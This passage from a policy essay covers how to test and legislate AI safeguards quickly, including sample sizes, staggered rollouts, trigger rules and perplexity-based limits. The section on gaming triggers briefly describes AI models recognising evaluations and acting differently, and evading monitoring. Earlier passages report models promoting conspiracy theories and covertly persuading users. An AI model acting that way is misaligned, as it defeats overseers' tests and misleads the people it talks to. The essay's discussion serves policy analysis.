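The quickest design was misleading, though. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the single open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could be chance. Most earlier evidence came from single conversations. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 of them in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and found that AI beat champion debaters. That result could be right and still be a poor guide to how a chatbot affects people who mostly ask it about things like recipes.

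### How many cases a test needs

*All about sample-size calculations* gives the usual rule of thumb for comparing two groups of equal size, in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023):

cases per group = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

The variance measures how much outcomes differ from case to case, and the effect is the smallest difference the evaluators want to detect. The number 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% chance of a false positive if the policy does nothing and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

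Suppose an agency's AI system makes errors in 2% of applications, and officials want to know whether an extra check would cut that to 1%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is the rate times one minus the rate, which gives 0.0196 at 2% and 0.0099 at 1%. The average is 0.01475, so the agency needs

16 × 0.01475 ÷ 0.01² = 2,360

or about 2,400 cases per group. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough cases for both groups.

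| Fall in error rate | Cases per group | Time at 500 cases a month | Time at 5,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 2,400 | 9 to 10 months | 1 month |
| 2% to 1.5% | 11,000 | 3.7 years | 4 to 5 months |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 24,000 | 8 years | 10 months |

Other things equal, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out. The increase is slightly larger here because the variance is also higher. The last row matters for AI in particular because if a new model makes a tenth as many errors, a test of whether a safeguard halves them needs ten times as many cases.

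The agency can get more cases by adding offices, as RECOVERY did with hospitals. If the agency had several checks to test, a platform trial would save cases. But the rule assumes that cases are independent, and errors in one office may all come from the same badly trained clerk. Officials also have to guess the size of the effect in advance. If they guess too high, the test will probably miss a real but smaller benefit.

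### Planned looks at the results

Evaluators could also check the results as they come in and stop at the first significant one. This produces false positives, because every look gives chance another opportunity to cross the line. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how fast the problem grows when a treatment has no effect and researchers use the ordinary 5% threshold each time:

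| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Researchers can solve this by setting the number of looks at the data in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting randomised trials, says that researchers should write the method into the trial's protocol and ideally have an independent committee examine the data. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one planned look to a trial with 500 people per group raised the maximum to only 502 to 519 per group.

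Meta, which owns Facebook, has developed a version for testing changes to its products, described in *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026). Each day from the fifth, the software estimates the chance that the change would pass if the experiment ran to its end. The team launches the change if the estimate is above an upper limit, abandons it if the estimate is below a lower limit, and otherwise continues the experiment. On about 2,000 online experiments, this cut the average length by 43%, from 14 days to eight. A similar saving would shorten the agency's test at 500 cases a month from more than nine months to between five and six.

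Meta accepts a false positive rate of 10%, which is twice the usual limit and probably too high for a law. An experiment without a clear answer can run for 17 days instead of 14. The main concern in the paper is that staff don't stop when the rule tells them to. A team that ignores a signal to abandon a change gives that change more chances to look successful by luck. Experiments that stop early also tend to exaggerate the effect, as the interim figures for France's RSA did.

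Some newer methods let researchers check the results as often as they like during a test. In simulations in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), such methods kept false positives below 5% even with checks after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. But Perini and colleagues consider these methods too cautious for a test with a fixed deadline, because they reserve some of the allowed error for checks that will never happen.

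### Rolling out a rule in random order

A government that has already decided to adopt a policy can still learn from it by drawing lots for the order in which places start. Researchers call this a stepped wedge. All the places begin under the old rule, and one group switches at each step until everyone has the new one:

| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
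| A | Old | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New |

In months 4 to 9, evaluators can compare places under the new rule with places still waiting for it. They can also see whether the effect grows or fades over time, as the *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains.

Health researchers use a staggered rollout when they can't start everywhere at once. The protocol for *Implementation of evidence-based antenatal care in Mozambique* adds one randomly chosen clinic every two months, so the tenth starts in month 21. *Opportunistic treatment of hepatitis C virus infection (OPPORTUNI-C)* describes a plan to switch seven hospital departments in Norway to the approach being tested over 16 months.

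The stepped wedge design saves time because the roll-out and the test happen together, though it doesn't always shorten the test itself. Dreischulte, Grant and colleagues (2013) needed fewer doctors' practices when they used it for two Scottish prescribing trials, but warned in *Pro's and con's of the stepped wedge design in cluster randomised trials* that such trials may last longer than ordinary ones. If California and France had phased in their laws this way, both would have kept a comparison group for a year or more.

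The main danger is mistaking changes that happen over time for effects of the policy. More places are under the new rule in later months, so if AI tools are improving anyway, a careless analyst will credit the rule with the improvement. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* also lists the risks that places may adopt the new practice before their turn and that participants may differ from stage to stage.

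*Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes staggering the rollout of ordinary statutes and checks the method against ten British acts from 2026. It would suit three of them well, including acts on schools and policing, and five only with difficulty. If a tobacco law started in some places before others, for example, people could travel to buy cigarettes. The author thinks governments are unlikely to stagger laws, because ministers want results before the next election and their successors can easily cancel a half-finished reform.

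The method suits rules for organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and benefit offices, better than rules for developers, because a company that sells the same model everywhere can't easily apply a safeguard in only one region.

### Testing a safeguard on several models

If evaluators test a safeguard on only one model, they may have to start again when the company replaces that model. They can reduce this risk by choosing models from different companies and generations, then randomly assigning both the model and whether the safeguard is on. A safeguard that works on all of them is more likely to work on the next model.

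*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test should cover more than one model. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. Several leading models could raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them even without that instruction. A regulator who had tested only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that the instruction was unnecessary.

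Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports a similar lesson from a 2025 review of seven studies, in which the choice of model was one of the main reasons results differed. But getting a separate answer for each of five models takes five times as many cases, so the agency's test would need 24,000 instead of 4,800. A future model may also differ from all five.

### Reporting while the test runs

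Continuous reporting can reveal a failing test before it ends. Officials decide in advance which events to count, have the system record them automatically, and publish the totals on a fixed schedule.

Velez and colleagues used their chatbot's logs this way. They had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter at least one argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered such an argument. They estimate that reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks.

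They made the changes for all three groups, so the comparison stayed fair. But the result now applies to a chatbot that nudges people towards economics, and covert persuasion would probably be even weaker without the nudge. An evaluator who changed only one group's chatbot would not know which change had caused a difference between the groups.

Incident counts are hard to interpret without usage counts. If a system causes 20 incidents in 10,000 uses one month and 30 in 30,000 the next, incidents have risen by half but the rate has halved. Reports also depend on people's willingness to make them, and a rise may only mean that a company has started looking harder. In Utah, a physician reviews a weekly sample of AI acne prescriptions whether or not anyone complains, which avoids this reporting problem.

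### Simulated participants

Some researchers hope to replace part of a trial with a language model. They describe a person to the model, give it the policy or message, and ask how that person would respond. They repeat this for many people, with and without it, and take the difference in responses as the predicted effect.

Language models are often good at guessing which treatments work best. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects (1 would be perfect), and human forecasters did no better. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy for 276 field experiments, with weaker results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.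 In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups discussing foreign policy, and the effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a 62-country trial of climate messages. Three language models' predictions of the effects were off by about 9 percentage points, while those of simple statistical formulas fitted to human data were off by about 4. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers made the simulated answers more realistic but the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

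*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations with what people did in two trials that encouraged Covid vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. This is the test that matters most for policy. A cash payment in Sweden raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, but four models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training the models on a small pilot from the same trial brought their predictions closer to the result, but mostly because they copied the pilot, including its chance errors.

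Combining simulated and real answers improved the precision of the Swedish estimates as much as adding up to 15% more participants would have. That would save the agency a little over a month of its nine or ten months. A simple formula using four survey questions did nearly as well. These studies mostly used older models, and newer ones may do better, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

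For now, simulation is most useful for choosing which of several ideas to test on people. Even then, officials should be careful with predictions about particular groups. In the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) find that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

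### What nobody can hurry

Adding people to a trial doesn't help it detect effects that appear only after it ends. If an AI tutor weakened children's writing only after two years of use, a three-month trial with a million children would miss it. Evaluators can look for an early sign, such as how often children draft a paragraph without help, but such measures can mislead, as they have with some cancer drugs.

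Trials can't test safeguards against rare disasters either, because they would need too many cases. By the rule of thumb, showing that a safeguard halves a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases takes about 480,000 cases per group. At 5,000 cases a month across both groups, that would take 16 years. Where a single event would be a catastrophe, officials can't wait for enough events to compare the groups, so they have to rely on near misses, engineers' reasoning and tests of dangerous abilities.

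People also behave differently when they know a rule will end, which weakened the income experiments. The Seattle-Denver researchers partly dealt with this by giving some families five-year plans. A company facing a one-year audit pilot may hire consultants to get through it, whereas a permanent duty would give it a reason to train its own staff or withdraw the product. Attackers also have little reason to study a safeguard that protects only a few thousand people in a pilot, so it may look stronger there than it will once it protects millions.

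## How can a finding become binding sooner?

A finding becomes binding sooner if a legislature decides before the test begins who will act on the result and by when. Several kinds of law do this, and most of them shorten the decision lag.

| Design | Delay it shortens | Where governments have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Power for an agency to extend a pilot | Decision lag | Medicare's Innovation Center |
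| Trigger rule | Decision lag | American bans on additives that cause cancer |
| Sunset clause with a required evaluation | The wait for evidence before a law can start | Scotland's minimum alcohol price |
| Law that refers to an updatable standard | Decision lag for later revisions | The EU's AI Act |
| Approval before release | Decision lag | Medicines |
| Changes agreed in advance | Repeat reviews of an updated product | AI medical devices in the United States |

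### Letting an agency extend the pilot

Delegated authority helped Medicare's diabetes programme get its first rule within months of its main result. The statute that created the Innovation Center also bars courts from reviewing its decisions to expand a model, a protection few agencies have.

The main objection is that unelected officials who ran a pilot then get to make it law. A legislature can partly address this by requiring someone outside the programme to certify that the pilot meets set conditions, as Medicare's chief actuary does. It can also keep a veto. Under the AI Act, the European Parliament or the Council has three months, extendable by three more, to block a change the Commission makes using delegated power. Congress can't do this as easily, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house can't cancel an executive decision on its own. Congress has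 to pass a new law, which the president can veto. American legislators therefore have more reason to limit the power they delegate, and California's legislature dropped a proposal to let the attorney general write further AI rules.

Courts have also limited how agencies may use their powers. Stock exchanges charge brokers for some trades and pay them rebates for others, and the SEC wanted to know whether rebates influenced where brokers sent their customers' orders. In December 2018 it adopted a pilot that would have cut the maximum fee on 730 stocks, banned rebates on another 730 and left the rest unchanged. The exchanges sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court struck the pilot down before it started, because Congress had not authorised the SEC to impose heavy costs on exchanges just to collect data that might or might not lead to a rule.

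In September 2024 the SEC lowered the maximum fee on nearly all shares at once, without a pilot. Regulating the whole market proved easier than testing the idea on part of it, which is perverse if law is meant to follow evidence. The SEC's 2005 short-selling pilot had an easier legal path than the fee pilot, probably because it lifted a restriction rather than imposing one.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political significance. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended courts' 40-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, though it accepted that Congress can expressly leave a choice to an agency. Under these rulings, an agency that tried to license AI models under an old consumer protection statute would probably lose in court. A statute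 meant to make findings binding sooner should therefore state that the agency may run pilots, impose costs on companies in a pilot in order to learn something, and extend the rule if the pilot succeeds.

### Deciding the rule before the result

A trigger rule goes further than delegation because it fixes in advance what follows from a finding, which leaves officials little to decide. One of the oldest examples is the Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960. It bars the FDA from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals.

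In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, after experiments found bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban that year and kept renewing the block. Researchers later concluded that saccharin causes the tumours through a process specific to rats, so the block turned out to be justified.

In 1990 the FDA banned Red No. 3, a food colouring, in cosmetics because it caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The Delaney Clause, which prohibits colourings found to cause cancer in animals, applied equally to food, but the FDA did not ban it there until January 2025, when it acted on a petition that campaigners had filed in 2022. Food makers have until January 2027 to comply. The clause set no deadline for a ban, so the decision lag for food was about 35 years.

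Legislatures can also suspend or repeal their own triggers. A 1997 law required cuts to the fees that Medicare pays doctors whenever spending exceeded a target. Congress postponed the cuts 17 times and then repealed the formula in 2015. A trigger that hurts an organised group every year is unlikely to last.

The strongest objection to trigger rules is that a test may reveal something important that the trigger ignores, as the income experiments did with divorce. One reply is to make the rule a default that a minister can override. In the earlier sample-size example, an agency wants to know whether an extra check reduces its AI system's errors. The law could require every benefits office to adopt the check within three months if it cuts errors by at least a quarter and chance is an unlikely explanation, unless the minister publishes reasons for refusing. A successful check would then become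 mandatory even if the minister did nothing.

### Scotland's expiring law

A legislature can act before the evidence is in by including a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Scotland did this in its 2012 act setting a minimum price for alcohol. The act would lapse six years after the price took effect, and ministers had to report on its effects after five years.

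| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Act adopted | 29 June 2012 | |
| Minimum price in force | 1 May 2018 | 5.8 years |
| Main evaluation published | 27 June 2023 | 5.2 years |
| Parliament votes to keep the price | 17 April 2024 | 0.8 years |
| Higher price in force | 30 September 2024 | 0.5 years |

A lawsuit caused the long first gap. The Scotch Whisky Association argued that the price broke EU trade law, and the case went through Scottish and European courts before the UK Supreme Court rejected it in November 2017. A sunset clause does not prevent this kind of delay, but it may have helped the government's case, since a temporary measure with a compulsory review is easier to defend as proportionate.

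Public Health Scotland's evaluation compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, and estimated that the policy had cut deaths caused directly by alcohol by 13.4%, or about 156 a year. It also estimated a 4.1% fall in hospital admissions, but that could have been chance. There was little sign that people dependent on alcohol drank less, and some of them spent less on food instead. Critics pointed out that alcohol deaths in 2022 were the highest since 2008. That doesn't refute the estimate, which concerns how many people would have died without the policy. But the estimate depends heavily on the comparison with England, especially as the pandemic fell in the middle of the study.

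Members of the Scottish Parliament voted 88 to 28 to keep the policy and raised the minimum price from 50p to 65p per unit of alcohol. The vote came 13 days before the law would have expired. Without the deadline, the decision might easily have taken longer. Ministers had announced the 50p price in 2012, and inflation had been reducing its value since.

Critics of sunset clauses argue that legislators renew laws out of habit, and that businesses won't invest in complying with a rule that may expire. Habitual renewal is a real problem, and England's e-scooter trials show how easy renewal can be. Requiring an evaluation by a body that did not write the policy makes thoughtless renewal harder, though it can't prevent it. The investment problem matters more for AI rules than for alcohol pricing, because a shop only has to change its prices, while an AI company may have to hire staff and build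 new systems.

Six years would also be far too long for most AI rules. A clause of about two years, with the evaluation due at 18 months, would catch an outdated rule before companies had spent many years obeying it.

### Rules that point to something an agency can update

A statute can state a general duty and leave the detail to a standard, a code or a list that somebody else keeps current. This can make every later revision much quicker, but it doesn't speed up the first rule. The EU's duties for high-risk AI were even delayed because the standards were late.

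The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission change several of its parts without a full new law. The Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk systems if they fall within the list's eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already there. It can also change the amount of computing power, currently 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each year it must check whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need amending, although changing the banned practices does take a full new law. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, reports from national sandboxes can recommend changes to the Commission's own measures as well as to the Act. The Commission could change its own measures without waiting for the full legislative process.

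The EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law, so the Commission couldn't use delegated powers to create a new area of high-risk AI. American law is stricter about private standards. A federal regulation can adopt a published standard, but only the edition the agency approved, so each new edition needs another round of rulemaking. This rule is sensible because otherwise a private committee could change the law by revising its own document.

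The computing thresholds show why somebody needs the power to revise them. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that pushed capabilities forward. If SB 53 counts computing power the same way, its duty to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model would not cover these models. Anthropic would still have to follow its safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it, whereas the European Commission can change the EU threshold itself.

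### Approval first, and changes agreed in advance

Requiring approval before release removes most of the decision lag, as it does for drugs, but it delays every product, including the safe ones. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 131 days, as METR estimates, it would grow about 14-fold during an average drug review of 16.2 months. By then, few companies would still want to release the model they had applied for.

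A legislature could require approval before release for only the few most capable models and set a short deadline for the decision. It would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Before 1962, American drug law let the product go on sale in that case. That default suits a product whose worst failure is mild, but keeping the product off the market is better if it could cause a catastrophe. Approval before release would not cover a company's internal use of a model, where much of the risk may lie if AI is helping to build its successors.

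Updates are another weak point, because a company that has to reapply after every change will either stop improving its product or stop reporting changes. Congress addressed this for medical devices in December 2022. A maker of AI software can now include a plan in its FDA application that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but it has to apply again for changes that go beyond the plan.

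Companies could write vague plans and stretch them, so the FDA requires them to set out the tests and pass marks in writing beforehand and to keep the device to its original purpose. The plan is in effect a small trigger rule, under which a new version that passes the agreed test may go to patients. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned it and had it assessed at the start. Neither approach helps much with a general-purpose model, because its maker can't list in advance what the next version will be able to do.

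### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed rules for their own industry that use several of these designs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the proposal an early outline of legislation, with five elements:

| Element | What the law would require | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Duty that produces evidence |
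| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or internal use | Approval before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access much like an employee's | Duty that produces evidence |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one | Trigger rule |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past a capability threshold without matching gains in safety | Trigger rule |

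The power to block internal training goes well beyond what the state laws require. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. This is also good legal advice, given how American courts now treat agencies that act on vague authority.

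The speed limit is the easiest element to picture as a working trigger. The end of a training run triggers a wait, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. A wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly half to two thirds of METR's 131-day doubling time. But somebody still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and it may be hard to separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them stronger.

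Anthropic is trying out a waiting period on itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could become a useful pilot if the embedded evaluators report what Anthropic found in that time that it would otherwise have missed. But Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days, and a 14-day wait can't show the drawbacks of a wait that long.

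Passing the law would take longer than any of this. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a statute that gives an agency standing powers has to get through them at least once.

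OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They want shared limits so that careful companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

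Set beside two existing trigger rules, both proposals have gaps:

| | Additives that cause cancer | Short selling since 2010 | Altman and Brockman | Amodei's pacing element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cancer in people or animals | Fall in a share's price | Perplexity, perhaps with others | Capability, measure not chosen |
| Threshold | Any | 10% in a day | Not set | Not set |
| Who measures | FDA | The exchange that lists the share | Not set | Government or licensed testers |
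| Consequence | Ban | Limits on short sales until the end of the next day | No further until safeguards are shown | No training or deployment until safety catches up |

Both AI proposals also need a second trigger for when a company may resume. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the essay by OpenAI's chief scientist that started the discussion, suggests a concrete advance in people's ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Such an advance is much harder to specify than a limit. A commenter on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If so, either the limit would hold for a very long time or companies would declare the condition for resuming met on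 weak evidence.

### How companies can game a trigger

OpenAI's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

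Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in it as a limit. One is that it misses progress in the second stage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
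|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite however capable it was, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z.

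The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall, or 52% as fast (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the result holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also put more effort into everything else. Still,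 halving the pace would be worthwhile because it would give regulators twice as long to respond.

A limit on loss per token could treat companies unfairly even if they are all honest. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models are equally unsure about a word, each with a total loss of 1.2. The model that reads the word as one token has a loss per token of 1.2, while the model that splits it in two has a loss per token of 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that an uncorrected limit would therefore bind Anthropic first. Measuring loss per word or per character fixes this, and OpenAI staff quickly agreed that a correction would be easy. But Kaplan works for Anthropic, which the uncorrected measure would hurt, and prefers a score that comes from inside the company, so neither side is a neutral judge of which measure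 to use.

Gaming is an old problem with triggers. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run cleaner during them, which American regulators exposed in 2015. With AI, the model itself may recognise the test even if the company has no wish to cheat. Pachocki expects models to become still better at telling when someone is evaluating them.

A legislature can make gaming harder by using several measures and applying the rule when a model crosses the threshold on any one of them. Kaplan proposes tracking three alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests others, such as how a company divides its computing power. Most of these figures exist only inside the companies,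 so a trigger that uses them depends on evaluators with access to the raw data. The agency also needs the power to replace a measure once companies have learned to game it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as one measure among several, which seems the best use for it.

### One rule on two schedules

Suppose a government wants to know whether hospitals should have a second AI system check the first one's recommendations. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real programme.

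| Step | Ordinary route, months | Standing powers and a trigger, months |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the pilot | 9 | 2 |
| Run it | 24 | 6 |
| Analyse the results | 9 | 1 |
| Adopt the rule | 18 | 3 |
| Bring it into force | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 72 | 13 |

The fast schedule saves the government 59 months, 26 from the faster test and 33 from the standing powers and trigger. The process would still take 39 months if the government only changed the law, and 46 if it only sped up the test, so it needs both to get close to a year. With a doubling time of 131 days, the length of tasks AI can complete would still grow about eightfold in the 13 months the fast schedule takes, but the finding would at least concern systems that hospitals had used recently.

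Parts of the 13-month schedule are optimistic. Medicare took seven months to write a first rule on diabetes coaching, even though it already had the necessary power. American agencies must normally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, or 60 days for a major rule, so one month would be the legal minimum for a minor rule and too short for a major one. The schedule also leaves out the time needed to pass the statute that creates the standing powers. If that took the usual 18 months, the first rule would arrive after 31 months, and only later rules would arrive after 13.

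The fast schedule gives up much knowledge. With the same number of patients each month, a six-month test has a quarter as many patients as a 24-month one, so the smallest effect it can reliably detect is twice as large. It would also miss any harm that takes a year to appear, such as doctors losing the habit of checking for themselves. One month of analysis leaves outside researchers no time to find a mistake, as Cain did in the divorce finding from Seattle and Denver. Hospitals with a month to prepare may buy whatever checking system is available, much as California's schools hired whoever was available to teach.

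A trigger also gives up public debate after the pilot. During 18 months in a legislature, patients, nurses and rival companies can object to things that nobody thought to measure. Under a trigger, they would have to raise those objections before the pilot begins, when few people are paying attention. That may be acceptable for a checking rule in hospitals, which the government can easily withdraw. The rule could expire after 24 months, with hospitals joining in random order so that researchers keep a comparison group for as long as possible. Legislators would then vote on whether to keep it nearly two years earlier than under the slow pilot, with about as much evidence.
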